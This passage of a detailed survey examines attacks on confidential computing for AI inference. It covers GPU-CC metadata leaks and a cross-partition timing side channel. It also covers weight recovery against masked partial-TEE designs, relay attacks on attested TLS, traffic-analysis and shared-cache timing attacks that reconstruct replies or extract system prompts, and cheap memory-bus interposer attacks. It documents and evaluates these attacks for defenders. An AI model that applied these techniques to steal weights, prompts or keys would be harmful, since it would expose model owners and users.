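| Programs using CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform | Probably all sensitive data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first route leaks the most. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its header in plaintext, including how many queue slots the command takes up. If it takes up more than one, the host can guess the type of command with high accuracy. The queue's read and write positions are also in plaintext. By changing them, the host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though it can't alter the commands themselves. Gu and colleagues describe this attack as possible but don't show it disrupting a real program.

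For the second route, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one guest. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the command queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers recommend making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

When the guest frees GPU memory, the driver sends commands to a security processor called SEC2 to wipe it. The driver signs these commands, so the host can't change them. But SEC2 can't encrypt data, so its completion reply is unprotected. A host that forged this reply might cause the driver to treat the memory as wiped when it wasn't. The unified-memory route has a similar weakness in its setup channel, where the host could point SEC2 to false commands. SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

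None of the first five routes exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But prompts and weights normally travel by the sixth route, which the researchers could examine only indirectly because NVIDIA doesn't publish the code. They intercepted calls to the encryption library and saw CUDA using the expected keys. As further evidence, Asad and Grunseid recorded the guest's encryption library decrypting 8.44 gibibytes while a program copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the guest, so essentially all of that data must have crossed PCIe encrypted.

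Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That seems fair, though the evidence for bulk data is weaker than for the other routes. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a response. It isn't clear which of the leaks NVIDIA considers flaws or plans to fix.

### Why a broken CVM exposes the GPU

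GPU-CC assumes that the guest is safe. The guest handles weights and prompts in plaintext, holds the session keys, configures the GPU and usually checks the GPU's attestation report.

A host that uses an attack such as Staleus to read and change an AMD guest's memory could steal any prompts there. It could also look for the session keys, which would let it decrypt data in the bounce buffers, or change the guest's software to accept a GPU that isn't in confidential mode. The GPU's own protections would still work, but they wouldn't help, because the attacker would control the commands the GPU receives. The same problem arises if someone has stolen the processor's attestation keys, since they can then defeat the GPU's attestation too.

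An attacker inside the guest can also try to attack the GPU's caches and memory. Gu and colleagues point out that most published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs require this kind of direct access. Installing processor fixes is therefore just as urgent with GPU-CC, even if the model spends nearly all its time on the GPU.

Bounce buffers also limit the harm a compromised GPU can do to the guest. The GPU can read the data it receives, but it can reach only the guest's shared memory. Once GPUs have direct access to private memory, a compromised one could do more harm. Customers would get better performance but would have to trust the GPU more.

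### Neighbors on the same GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets a cloud provider split one GPU into as many as seven partitions. Each partition has its own computing units, memory and part of the GPU's shared cache. This should stop the usual cache attacks, because one customer's program can't push another's data out of the cache.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found a different leak on the H100. It comes from memory barriers, which make a GPU finish certain memory operations before it starts others. A barrier in one partition slightly delays some reads in the others. The attacker runs many such reads at once and times them. The reads took about 0.7% longer on average while another partition repeatedly triggered barriers.

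On Hopper, a barrier occurs whenever a program launches a kernel, which here means a function that runs on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A language model launches thousands of kernels. In one test, a single request to the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo caused about 19,000 launches. The pattern of launches depends on the model's design and on what the model is doing.

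The attacker needs only an ordinary account with access to another partition on the same GPU. The researchers recorded 300 traces of three seconds each for 20 models, with varying prompts, and trained a classifier to recognize the models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of traces it recognized, was 94.28%. Knowing the model could help an attacker choose an attack that works on it.

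The traces also showed when GPT-Neo was reading the prompt and when it was writing the reply. Launches are further apart while a model reads, because it processes the whole prompt at once and each kernel takes longer. It then writes one token at a time, so the time spent writing reveals the number of tokens in the reply. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack got the exact number 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate for some models. The researchers found it very difficult for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 because that model reads prompts so quickly.

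These results don't reveal words, but lengths can hint at the task. For example, a long prompt with a short reply suggests a summary. Measuring the token counts also requires the victim to process one request at a time. If it processes several at once, the attacker might see the reply lengths but couldn't match them to prompts. Activity in other partitions adds noise because the attacker can't tell whose kernels caused a delay. When two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second, the maximum rate at which the researchers could send data between partitions this way fell from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second.

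*Behind Bars* doesn't test partitioning together with GPU-CC, because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that supports both. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes only modes that give whole GPUs to a single guest. A customer using one of those modes has no neighbor on the same GPU, so this attack doesn't apply. But NVIDIA has presented partitioning as part of its plans for confidential computing and listed cache attacks as mitigated. The finding casts doubt on the mitigation claim for Hopper.

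GPU-CC might make the attack harder in practice because it restricts some timers to prevent timing attacks. Asad and Grunseid could still read another clock on the GPU under GPU-CC, so the restriction might not be enough.

The attack also worked on the H200, another Hopper GPU. It didn't work against language models on the older A30 and A100, where launching a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier. The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper but said that Blackwell has stronger isolation between partitions, which weakens the signal. Customers can combine small kernels into fewer, larger ones, but this takes considerable work and may not be possible with NVIDIA's closed libraries. They could also rent a second partition and trigger random barriers there to hide their activity.

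Even if it does not share the GPU, a hostile host could presumably estimate a reply's length by watching the bounce buffer as new tokens return to the guest.

### Congestion on shared links

Encryption also doesn't hide how busy a link is. All partitions of a GPU share its PCIe link, and *Behind Bars* describes earlier attacks that measured delays on it to learn about another partition's workload. These attacks need a lot of traffic, so they are much more useful against training, or models too large for the GPU's memory, than against a model that fits on the GPU and is only answering prompts.

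NVLink could leak in a similar way, since GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly. Hopper's multi-GPU mode avoids congestion between tenants by giving one guest all eight GPUs and all four switches that connect them. Blackwell allows up to eight GPUs per guest. If a provider divided those GPUs between two guests that shared switches, one guest might learn something about the other's workload from delays, even if NVLink traffic were encrypted.

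### Leaving the GPU outside the TEE

Phones and many other devices have a TEE but no confidential GPU. A company could run a secret model entirely inside the TEE, but this is often too slow, so the partly protected designs mentioned earlier send disguised weights and data to an unprotected GPU. The adversary is the device's owner, who wants to copy the weights.

In a design called TransLinkGuard, the company shuffles the model's weights before installing them. Only the TEE has the order, and the model gives useful answers only if the TEE shuffles the data to match. To hide the order from the GPU, the TEE also adds a secret list of numbers, called a mask, to the data.

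Leaving the shuffling aside, suppose the GPU has to multiply a list of numbers a by a matrix of weights W. The TEE adds a mask m and sends a + m to the GPU, which returns

(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE subtracts mW to get the correct answer, aW. A fresh random mask each time would completely hide a, but calculating mW takes the TEE as much work as calculating aW, so using the GPU saves no work.

A tempting shortcut is to prepare a few masks n₁, …, n_K in advance, along with their products n₁W, …, n_KW. For each calculation, the TEE picks random numbers α₁, …, α_K and combines the prepared masks:

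m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

Combining prepared masks is much faster than computing a fresh one because the TEE only has to add up a few lists of numbers. For one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this takes 0.23 milliseconds with ten prepared masks, compared with 70 milliseconds for a fresh mask, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

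The new masks look random, but they all follow the same pattern. Suppose there is only one prepared mask, (1, 2). The TEE then hides two numbers x and y as x + α and y + 2α. An attacker who doubles the first and subtracts the second gets

2(x + α) − (y + 2α) = 2x − y

In the Llama model, each mask is a list of 14,336 numbers. Ten prepared masks can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, so an attacker can find calculations that cancel all of them, whatever the value of α.

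An attacker who controls the GPU can choose the data that it sends to the TEE for masking. They first supply only zeros, so the TEE returns bare masks. A dozen or so samples are enough to work out how to cancel every mask the TEE can make. The attacker then supplies a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. After canceling the mask, they can see where the TEE moved the 1. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order, which lets the attacker recover the weights.

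At about six minutes per layer, as mentioned earlier, unlocking all 32 layers of the Llama model would take just over three hours. The researchers attacked a simulation of a design like TransLinkGuard and assumed that it would use prepared masks for speed. The attack therefore shows that this shortcut is unsafe, but they did not test it on a commercial product.

Preparing more masks doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can collect more samples. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory also has room for at most about 56 masks per layer. Fresh masks would stop the attack, but they made the model 37 to 55 times slower in tests on Intel SGX. The wait for the first word of a reply to a 128-token prompt rose from 3.61 seconds to 187 seconds.

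The same shortcut can undermine checks on the GPU's results. Soter, another design, mixes test inputs with real data and checks whether the GPU returns the right answers for the tests. It makes each test by combining ten fixed inputs, so an attacker can learn the pattern from the traffic, then answer the tests correctly while changing the results for real data.

In a data center, GPU-CC now removes most of the reason to take these risks. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 1 to 3% on B200s with well-configured software, although standard configurations could be 30 to 40% slower. On a phone without a confidential GPU, a company still has to run the model slowly, run a smaller one inside the TEE, or accept that a determined owner may be able to copy the weights.

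## What can an attacker on the network connection do?

Most people reach a protected AI service over the internet, through equipment that neither they nor the guest controls. An active attacker on that route can alter, drop or redirect messages, or pose as the service. A passive attacker only records the encrypted traffic, which is harder to detect. A hostile host can carry out both kinds of attack.

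### Why the report has to be tied to the connection

An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but anyone could control the machine at the other end. A valid attestation report shows that a genuine TEE somewhere started the right software. Even with both, the client can't tell whether the connection ends inside that TEE. An attacker could answer the client's connection on their own machine and present a report from someone else's machine.

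Attested TLS protocols combine a TLS connection with attestation of the server. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that without a link between the attestation and the connection, a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own. Intel's early attested TLS protocol therefore put information about the connection's key into the server's certificate.

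### Attested TLS, message by message

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how their platform, Cocos AI, made these connections in early 2026. Its client and guest followed the usual steps of TLS 1.3 with attestation added:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, from which nobody can practically work out x. It also sends a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
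2. The guest picks its own secret y and sends gʸ. Both sides can now calculate gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't. They derive keys from it and encrypt everything that follows.
3. The guest creates a new pair of signing keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the client's nonce and asks the processor for an attestation report containing the hash.
4. The guest sends a certificate that contains the public key and the report.
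5. The guest signs a record of the conversation so far with the private key, which proves that it has that key. It then sends a message called Finished.
6. The client checks the report's signature and measurement, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the report. If everything matches, it sends its own Finished message and then its data.

The nonce shows that the report is new, and the hash shows that the TEE attested to this public key. Cocos AI's client skipped the usual check of the server's certificate, so its security depended on the report.

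### How a relay attack works

Suppose the guest puts only the nonce in its report. The attacker intercepts the client's first message and opens a separate connection to the real guest, using the same nonce. The guest returns a genuine report, which the attacker copies into a certificate containing the attacker's own public key. The attacker then picks a secret z and sends the client gᶻ.

The client finds a genuine processor, the right software and the right nonce, so it accepts the connection. But it has agreed on the shared secret gˣᶻ with the attacker, who can now read the prompt and pass it to the real guest.

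For this attack, the attacker must control the route between the client and the service and be able to connect to the real guest as a customer would, but doesn't have to break the TEE. If the client also requires an ordinary certificate for the service's web address, the attacker needs one too. That would stop most outsiders, but not a dishonest service operator, which already has one.

Putting the public key's hash in the report, as Cocos AI did, blocks this version because the attacker can't substitute another key. They would have to steal the guest's private signing key and use it in step 5. In TLS 1.3, that key only signs messages, so the attacker can't use it to decrypt connections recorded earlier. They have to intercept a new connection while it is being set up.

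### Diversion to another TEE

In a diversion attack, the client connects to a genuine TEE running the expected software, but on the wrong machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested TLS protocols did not verify which server the client had reached. One compromised TEE anywhere in the world could therefore receive connections meant for any server running the same software.

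The attacker needs control of the route and a TEE they can break into, such as a server in their own building. They don't need access to the machine the client meant to reach. Choosing a well-guarded data center doesn't help if the client would accept a report from any other machine.

Tying the report more closely to the connection doesn't solve this problem, because the connection and the report already belong to the same machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the client also check which organization the machine belongs to. The customer then has to trust one more organization.

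### The 2026 formal analysis

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a broader study of relay attacks, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). It covers protocols that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in steps 1 to 6. The paper appeared at the peer-reviewed security conference ESORICS 2026.

They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. As in the Dolev-Yao model, the attacker controls the network. Unlike in that model, some of the cryptography can be weak, though the researchers say that the published vulnerabilities don't depend on this. They also let the attacker obtain the guest's private TLS key. They then tested whether a report e always belongs to the connection on which the client receives it:

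client accepts e with secret s ∧ server produces e with secret t ⇒ s = t

They tested this for three secrets, one per level. Level 1 uses the Diffie-Hellman shared secret gˣʸ, level 2 uses the key that encrypts the client's side of the handshake, and level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's data, such as a prompt. A protocol that reaches level 3 also reaches the other two.

The table gives results for seven designs, which differ in what the guest puts in the report. The early exporter is a value calculated from the client's first message.

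| Contents of the report | Where used | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce from ordinary TLS | Meta's Private Processing, as described in July 2026 | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system listed | None |
| Early exporter | No system listed | 1 |
| Server's public key | No system listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system listed | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
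| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | 1 |

*Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft updated in November, lists all seven as vulnerable to relay attacks. A message from March, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), was more pessimistic and reported that no design reached even level 1. It also noted that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. That review did not use formal methods.

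The researchers' own design, which changes the message in step 5, reaches level 2. They argue that no report sent during the handshake can reach level 3, because the data key depends on the server's Finished message. The guest must send its report before the Finished message, so the report can't contain anything derived from that message.

### How serious is the stolen-key attack?

The first public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions early.

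Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding in February 2026 but pointed out that the attacker has to defeat the TEE's memory protection before starting the relay. An attack such as Staleus exposes everything in the guest, so the attacker could steal the prompts directly and would have little need for a relay. The relay is more useful if a side channel leaks only a key, or if poor random numbers let the attacker guess one. A stolen key could also expose many later users if the guest keeps using it.

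The attack on Cocos AI was much harder than the word "relay" implies. Cocos AI created a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract it before the client timed out. Side channels that need many repeated measurements would be little use, since the guest signs only once with each key. The missing link is still a weakness, because attestation should protect the client even when one key leaks.

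The published severity scores don't settle this question. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10, assuming a difficult attack by someone with local access. A second assessment, which *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) dates to 10 April, assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, which lowers the score to 6.3. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed 9.1 for a similar stolen-key relay against software by Privasys, using a newer version of the scale and treating the attack as coming over the network.

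*TEE Anchor* counts protocols that put the server's certificate in the report as robust against relay attacks, while Sardar and colleagues count them as broken. They disagree mainly about whether a protocol should stay secure if the server's key is stolen. This disagreement doesn't arise for designs whose report contains only a nonce, because the attacker doesn't have to steal anything.

### How developers responded

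Most of the affected developers changed or withdrew their designs:

- Cocos AI released version 0.9.0 with a new protocol. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, say that it reaches level 2 and fixes the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues describe the same release as a move to attestation after the handshake.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group declared its prototype vulnerable and archived it in July 2026.
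- Privasys archived its versions of the vulnerable protocol in September and also moved attestation to after the handshake. The flaw that OffSeq lists affected its software for TDX guests, with and without GPUs, until versions 0.6.27 and 0.2.43 respectively.
- Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published an advisory in July and later added an optional workaround that checks hardware identifiers. Customers who use it have to trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right ones.

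In late November 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as vulnerable. This is their own assessment, and for Meta they based it on the published specification. It doesn't show that anyone has intercepted WhatsApp users' messages. They also listed 20 published CVEs, but some concern other parts of the software, such as its security policies, so fewer than 20 are relay flaws.

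### The standards group's response

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard, has a working group called SEAT that is developing a standard for attested TLS. In March 2026, the group's chairs noted in their slides that the first proposal for attestation during the handshake was out of scope. Tschofenig and Sardar report in *SEAT Working Group meeting* that 7 people in a poll had read the revised version and 19 hadn't.

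The older draft standard in the table was withdrawn by its authors in July. Sardar and colleagues say its successor is still vulnerable because the report contains nothing derived directly from a secret that the client and server share.

Usama and Tiru (2026) presented the main alternative, in which the guest sends its report after the handshake. By then, both sides can calculate a value from the connection's secrets, and the guest includes this value in its report. In a relay attack, the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the guest would produce different values, so the client would notice the mismatch. This approach requires one extra exchange of messages. Sardar and colleagues believe it can reach level 3, but the formal analysis was still unfinished in March. Sardar is also an author of this proposal, so the criticism of the competing proposal isn't entirely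 disinterested.

Another risk is that, when the report arrives after the handshake, a program may use the connection before attestation has succeeded. A chatbot app, for example, could send its prompt to a server it has not yet verified. The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* meeting in November 2025 record Paul Wouters asking how to prevent such early use. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side gate that holds back the client's Finished message and any data until the client has verified the report, and discards them if verification fails.

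### What the size of each packet reveals

Even if the client is talking to the right TEE, a passive attacker can measure the encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time so that the user can start reading before it is complete. TLS hides the text but not its length, because encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message.

If a service sends each token separately, an eavesdropper can subtract the fixed part of each message's size and get the number of characters in every token. The reply "The rash is common" might produce the lengths 3, 5, 3 and 7, counting the spaces before words. Many other phrases have the same lengths, but far fewer make sense in a chatbot's answer.

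Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to turn these lengths back into text. They reconstructed one sentence at a time, using earlier sentences as context for later ones. They also trained the models on sample answers from the target chatbot, since chatbots tend to repeat certain phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and identified the topic of 55%. They demonstrated it on traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

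The attacker needs to see the traffic and tell the tokens apart. They also need sample answers for training, but they don't need an account on the victim's service while listening. The attack recovers replies rather than questions, but a reply can reveal a good deal about the question, such as that it concerned a rash.

A service can prevent this by sending the whole reply at once, but users then have to wait. It can also send several tokens together or add random padding to each message. Cloudflare added padding to its AI products in March 2024.

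### Recognizing a topic with Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft took on the easier task of recognizing conversations about one chosen topic. They recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted packets in replies to questions about money laundering and to unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of reply apart without reconstructing any text.

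They tested 28 language models from major providers. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged).

Mass surveillance is harder because most conversations are about something else. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in a thousand produces about ten false alarms in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also tested the attack with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was about money laundering, but it found only 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic. An internet provider or government that wanted a list of people to investigate could accept missing the rest.

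The attacker has to choose the topic in advance and collect training traffic from the model. The attack could work less well on real conversations, which change subject and contain earlier messages.

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouped tokens and fake packets as defenses. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. For instance, padding disguises packet sizes but leaves their timing visible. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed replies, and Mistral made a similar change. These measures should make token lengths much harder to recover, but they may not hide every topic.

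### Guessing another user's prompt from response times

An ordinary customer can also learn about other people's prompts without seeing any of their traffic. When two prompts start with the same text, a server can reuse the KV cache entries from the first and answer the second sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites cost reductions from this reuse of up to 90% for long prompts on Anthropic's Claude.

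The attacker sends a guess at the start of someone else's prompt and times how long the server takes to produce the first token of its reply. A faster reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt beginning the same way. Once the attacker has confirmed the prompt's first token, they try possible second tokens, and so on. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so they send batches of unrelated requests to push those guesses out before trying again.

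Song and colleagues used this to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. They could tell whether a token was in the cache with 99% accuracy, and wrongly reported a match in 0.3% of cases. They recovered 89% of tokens correctly on average, with about 111 queries per token. At that rate, a 100-token system prompt would take about 11,000 queries, which a service could notice or limit.

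Some servers also reuse a whole answer when a new question means much the same as an old one. "Recommend a comedy movie" might get the stored answer to "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". With the open-source program GPTCache, the researchers detected such matches with 81.4% accuracy in one attempt and 95.4% after five, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. This could reveal, for example, whether somebody had asked about a particular illness, though not their exact words.

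The attacker needs an account on a service that shares a cache between users, and must first measure the service's timing. An unsteady internet connection makes timing differences harder to detect. Song and colleagues found shared caches at services including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, and reported this to the developers and providers in September 2024. Their tests showed that the services could be exposed, but did not demonstrate reading other customers' prompts there.

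Servers can make guessing harder by sharing cache entries only for groups of several tokens, so the attacker has to guess the whole group at once. Song and colleagues warn that a match then saves more time and is easier to detect, so this slows the attack without stopping it. For stored answers, they suggest removing private details before looking for similar questions, which added about 4% overhead. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent leaks between users, but the service would lose the savings from text that many users share.

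### Which of these attacks does a TEE affect?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect of a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Relay, if the report contains only a nonce | Control of the route and a connection to the real guest | Prevents it if the report is properly tied to the connection |
| Relay with a stolen key | Control of the route and the guest's private TLS key | Makes the key harder to steal; a stronger tie can protect users even after a theft |
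| Diversion | Control of the route and a compromised TEE running the same software | Doesn't prevent it unless the client also checks which machine it reached |
| Token lengths and Whisper Leak | A view of the encrypted traffic | None |
| Shared-cache timing | An account on the service | None |

The table assumes that the attacker can't sign false reports. An attacker who has stolen a processor's attestation key can sign them, and so doesn't need to relay a genuine report.

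A TEE can't hide packet sizes, because the guest sends the packets. But if the operator publishes the guest's code, attestation lets users check that the guest pads replies and keeps a separate cache for each user.

The padding has to happen inside the guest. If a load balancer outside the guest adds it, an eavesdropper on the internet sees the padded messages, but the host still sees the unpadded ones. The host may also be able to count tokens as they cross the link between the CPU and the GPU, which padding the user's connection doesn't affect.

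## What can someone with brief physical access do?

Someone who can open a server for a few minutes can place an interposer between its processor and its memory. Researchers have used interposers to steal attestation keys, forge attestation reports and read data from protected virtual machines. These attacks also require control of the host's software, which a cloud provider has on its own machines.

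### Why server memory has no freshness check

The first version of SGX, designed for desktop computers, could detect stale data. It kept a counter for each piece of protected memory, increased it with every write, and used it to encrypt and authenticate the data. An attacker who restored old data would therefore have to restore the old counter too. To prevent this, the processor authenticated the counters with a second layer of counters, the second layer with a third, and so on. The top layer stayed inside the chip, where the attacker couldn't change it. The counters also made the same data look different each time the processor wrote it.

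This structure, called an integrity tree, takes up memory and slows programs down, because the processor has to fetch counters as well as data. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021), Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain that each extra layer lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. SGX grew from protecting 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues' 2026 poster on their TEE.fail attack. The tree would have needed four more layers to cover that increase, since three multiply the protected memory by 512 and four by 4,096.

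Intel removed the tree from its server processors instead, giving up integrity and replay protection against physical attackers. It kept both protections on the link between two processors in the same server. A link is easier to protect because both ends can count messages, while an ordinary memory module only stores what it receives.

Without the tree, Intel also needed another defense against aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same location in memory. Part of this defense is a search for aliases within SGX's protected memory when the machine starts. Johnson and colleagues write that no hardware could detect those aliases once the machine was running.

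AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, like Intel's, and also lacks a freshness check. Someone who can only watch the memory bus can therefore recognize repeated values by their ciphertext, and someone who can alter bus traffic can make a guest read old data.

### Reading the memory bus

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues had already attacked SGX through the memory bus, reading the unencrypted addresses to learn which memory an enclave was using. They put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and some companies argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such attacks.

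WireTap weakened that argument in September 2025. The attack used less than $1,000 of equipment to steal a signing key from an SGX server with DDR4 memory. Four weeks later, TEE.fail did the same on newer servers with DDR5 memory for a similar price. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, lists times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. Schneier says TEE.fail took three minutes.

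The key theft in TEE.fail relies on how a program creates a digital signature. The program picks a secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it handles several bits of k at once, using a small table with one entry for each possible combination of those bits. At each step, it picks the entry it needs. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries to recognize which entry the program picked. If each entry covers four bits, for example, 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

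The program uses each k only once, but one is enough. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. An attacker who knows k can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel servers need at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system to put the relevant data on the module they were monitoring. They also used page faults to tell when to record. The attack would be much harder for someone who had physical access but didn't control the host.

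The TEE.fail researchers had to slow the DDR5 memory down because their second-hand recording equipment couldn't keep up with it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the attack easier to notice.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a guest on an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which has no effect on a device attached to the bus. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL even though its signing code was constant-time.

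### How one stolen key harms users of other machines

Every Intel server that supports SGX or TDX has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. An Intel enclave uses the PCK to certify the keys that sign the server's attestation reports. An attacker who has stolen a PCK can certify a key of their own, then use it on any computer to sign reports with any contents.

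TEE.fail extracted a PCK from a server that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, and used the key to forge a TDX report with nonsense measurements. The standard checks still accepted the report as "UpToDate".

They then got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its encryption. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but users rely on the guest to confirm that it is using that particular GPU. With a forged report for the guest, the researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without TEE protection, and both passed the checks. The attack works because NVIDIA's system depends on the CVM as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

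Suppose a model owner uses only servers in a well-guarded data center, and its key management service gives the key that decrypts the model weights to any genuine Intel guest with the right measurement. An attacker with a PCK from their own server could forge the required attestation report and receive the key without entering the data center. Users' prompts are also at risk if the attacker can divert users' connections.

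Sharing a secret between machines creates a similar risk, even if nobody steals a PCK. Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs private programs in SGX, gives all its validators (the machines that run the network) the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one validator's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

The Ritual essay notes that running the same program at several companies makes its results more trustworthy, because one honest company can spot a wrong answer, but also gives attackers more places to steal any secret that every company holds. If 20 sites each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

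### Making two addresses share one location

BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, needs no interposer. A memory module has a small chip that tells the processor how much memory the module contains. As AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains, an attacker can change that information to make the module look larger than it is. Some of the processor's addresses then lead to memory locations that already have another address. *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on the attack, calls these "ghost" regions. On AMD servers, the hypervisor could use them to get around the Reverse Map Table, then corrupt a guest's ciphertext or replace it with an older copy.

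The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. Some attackers may not need to touch the server. According to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024), the researchers warned that an administrator could rewrite the chip with software if the manufacturer had left it unlocked, and that a compromised BIOS could also enable the attack. That possibility may help explain why AMD treated BadRAM as a flaw and assigned it CVE-2024-21944. Kaspersky's *BadRAM* reports that firmware updates for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors now detect modules altered this way, and that Intel's TDX appeared to have a similar check already.

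Battering RAM bypasses these checks because its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and creates aliases only afterwards. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

The attack is especially damaging on SGX servers because all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, and SGX relies on access controls to keep them apart. With an alias, an attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext, wait until the same address belongs to an enclave of their own, and put the ciphertext back. The processor then decrypts it for the attacker. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each guest its own key, but a guest's own old data still decrypts correctly if an attacker restores it. AMD acknowledged that aliasing could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP guests.

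### Dropping writes

DDR5 uses a new command format that makes Battering RAM's aliasing impractical. DDRop, published in September 2026 by a team that included several of the same researchers, attacks DDR5 by suppressing writes instead. Its interposer causes the memory module to reject a write as faulty, then blocks the error message. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, while the old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. As with CacheWarp, the guest may then act on outdated data, such as a permission it has already withdrawn.

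Researchers had foreseen this type of attack. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for safer memory, described how an attacker could leave stale data in place by interfering with command and address signals.

The parts for DDRop cost $159, and its interposer runs at DDR5's full speed, so the attacker doesn't have to slow the memory down. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. It also works on SEV-SNP and server versions of SGX, but the two most serious results are for TDX.

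On TDX, the attacker starts their own guest and leaves chosen data in a page of memory. The hypervisor then calls the TDX module to use that page for the guest's Secure Extended Page Tables. The module tries to clear the page first, but DDRop drops those writes, so the processor treats the attacker's data as valid table entries. The attacker's guest can then reach any location in the server's memory, including the control record that the TDX module keeps for each guest. This step worked every time.

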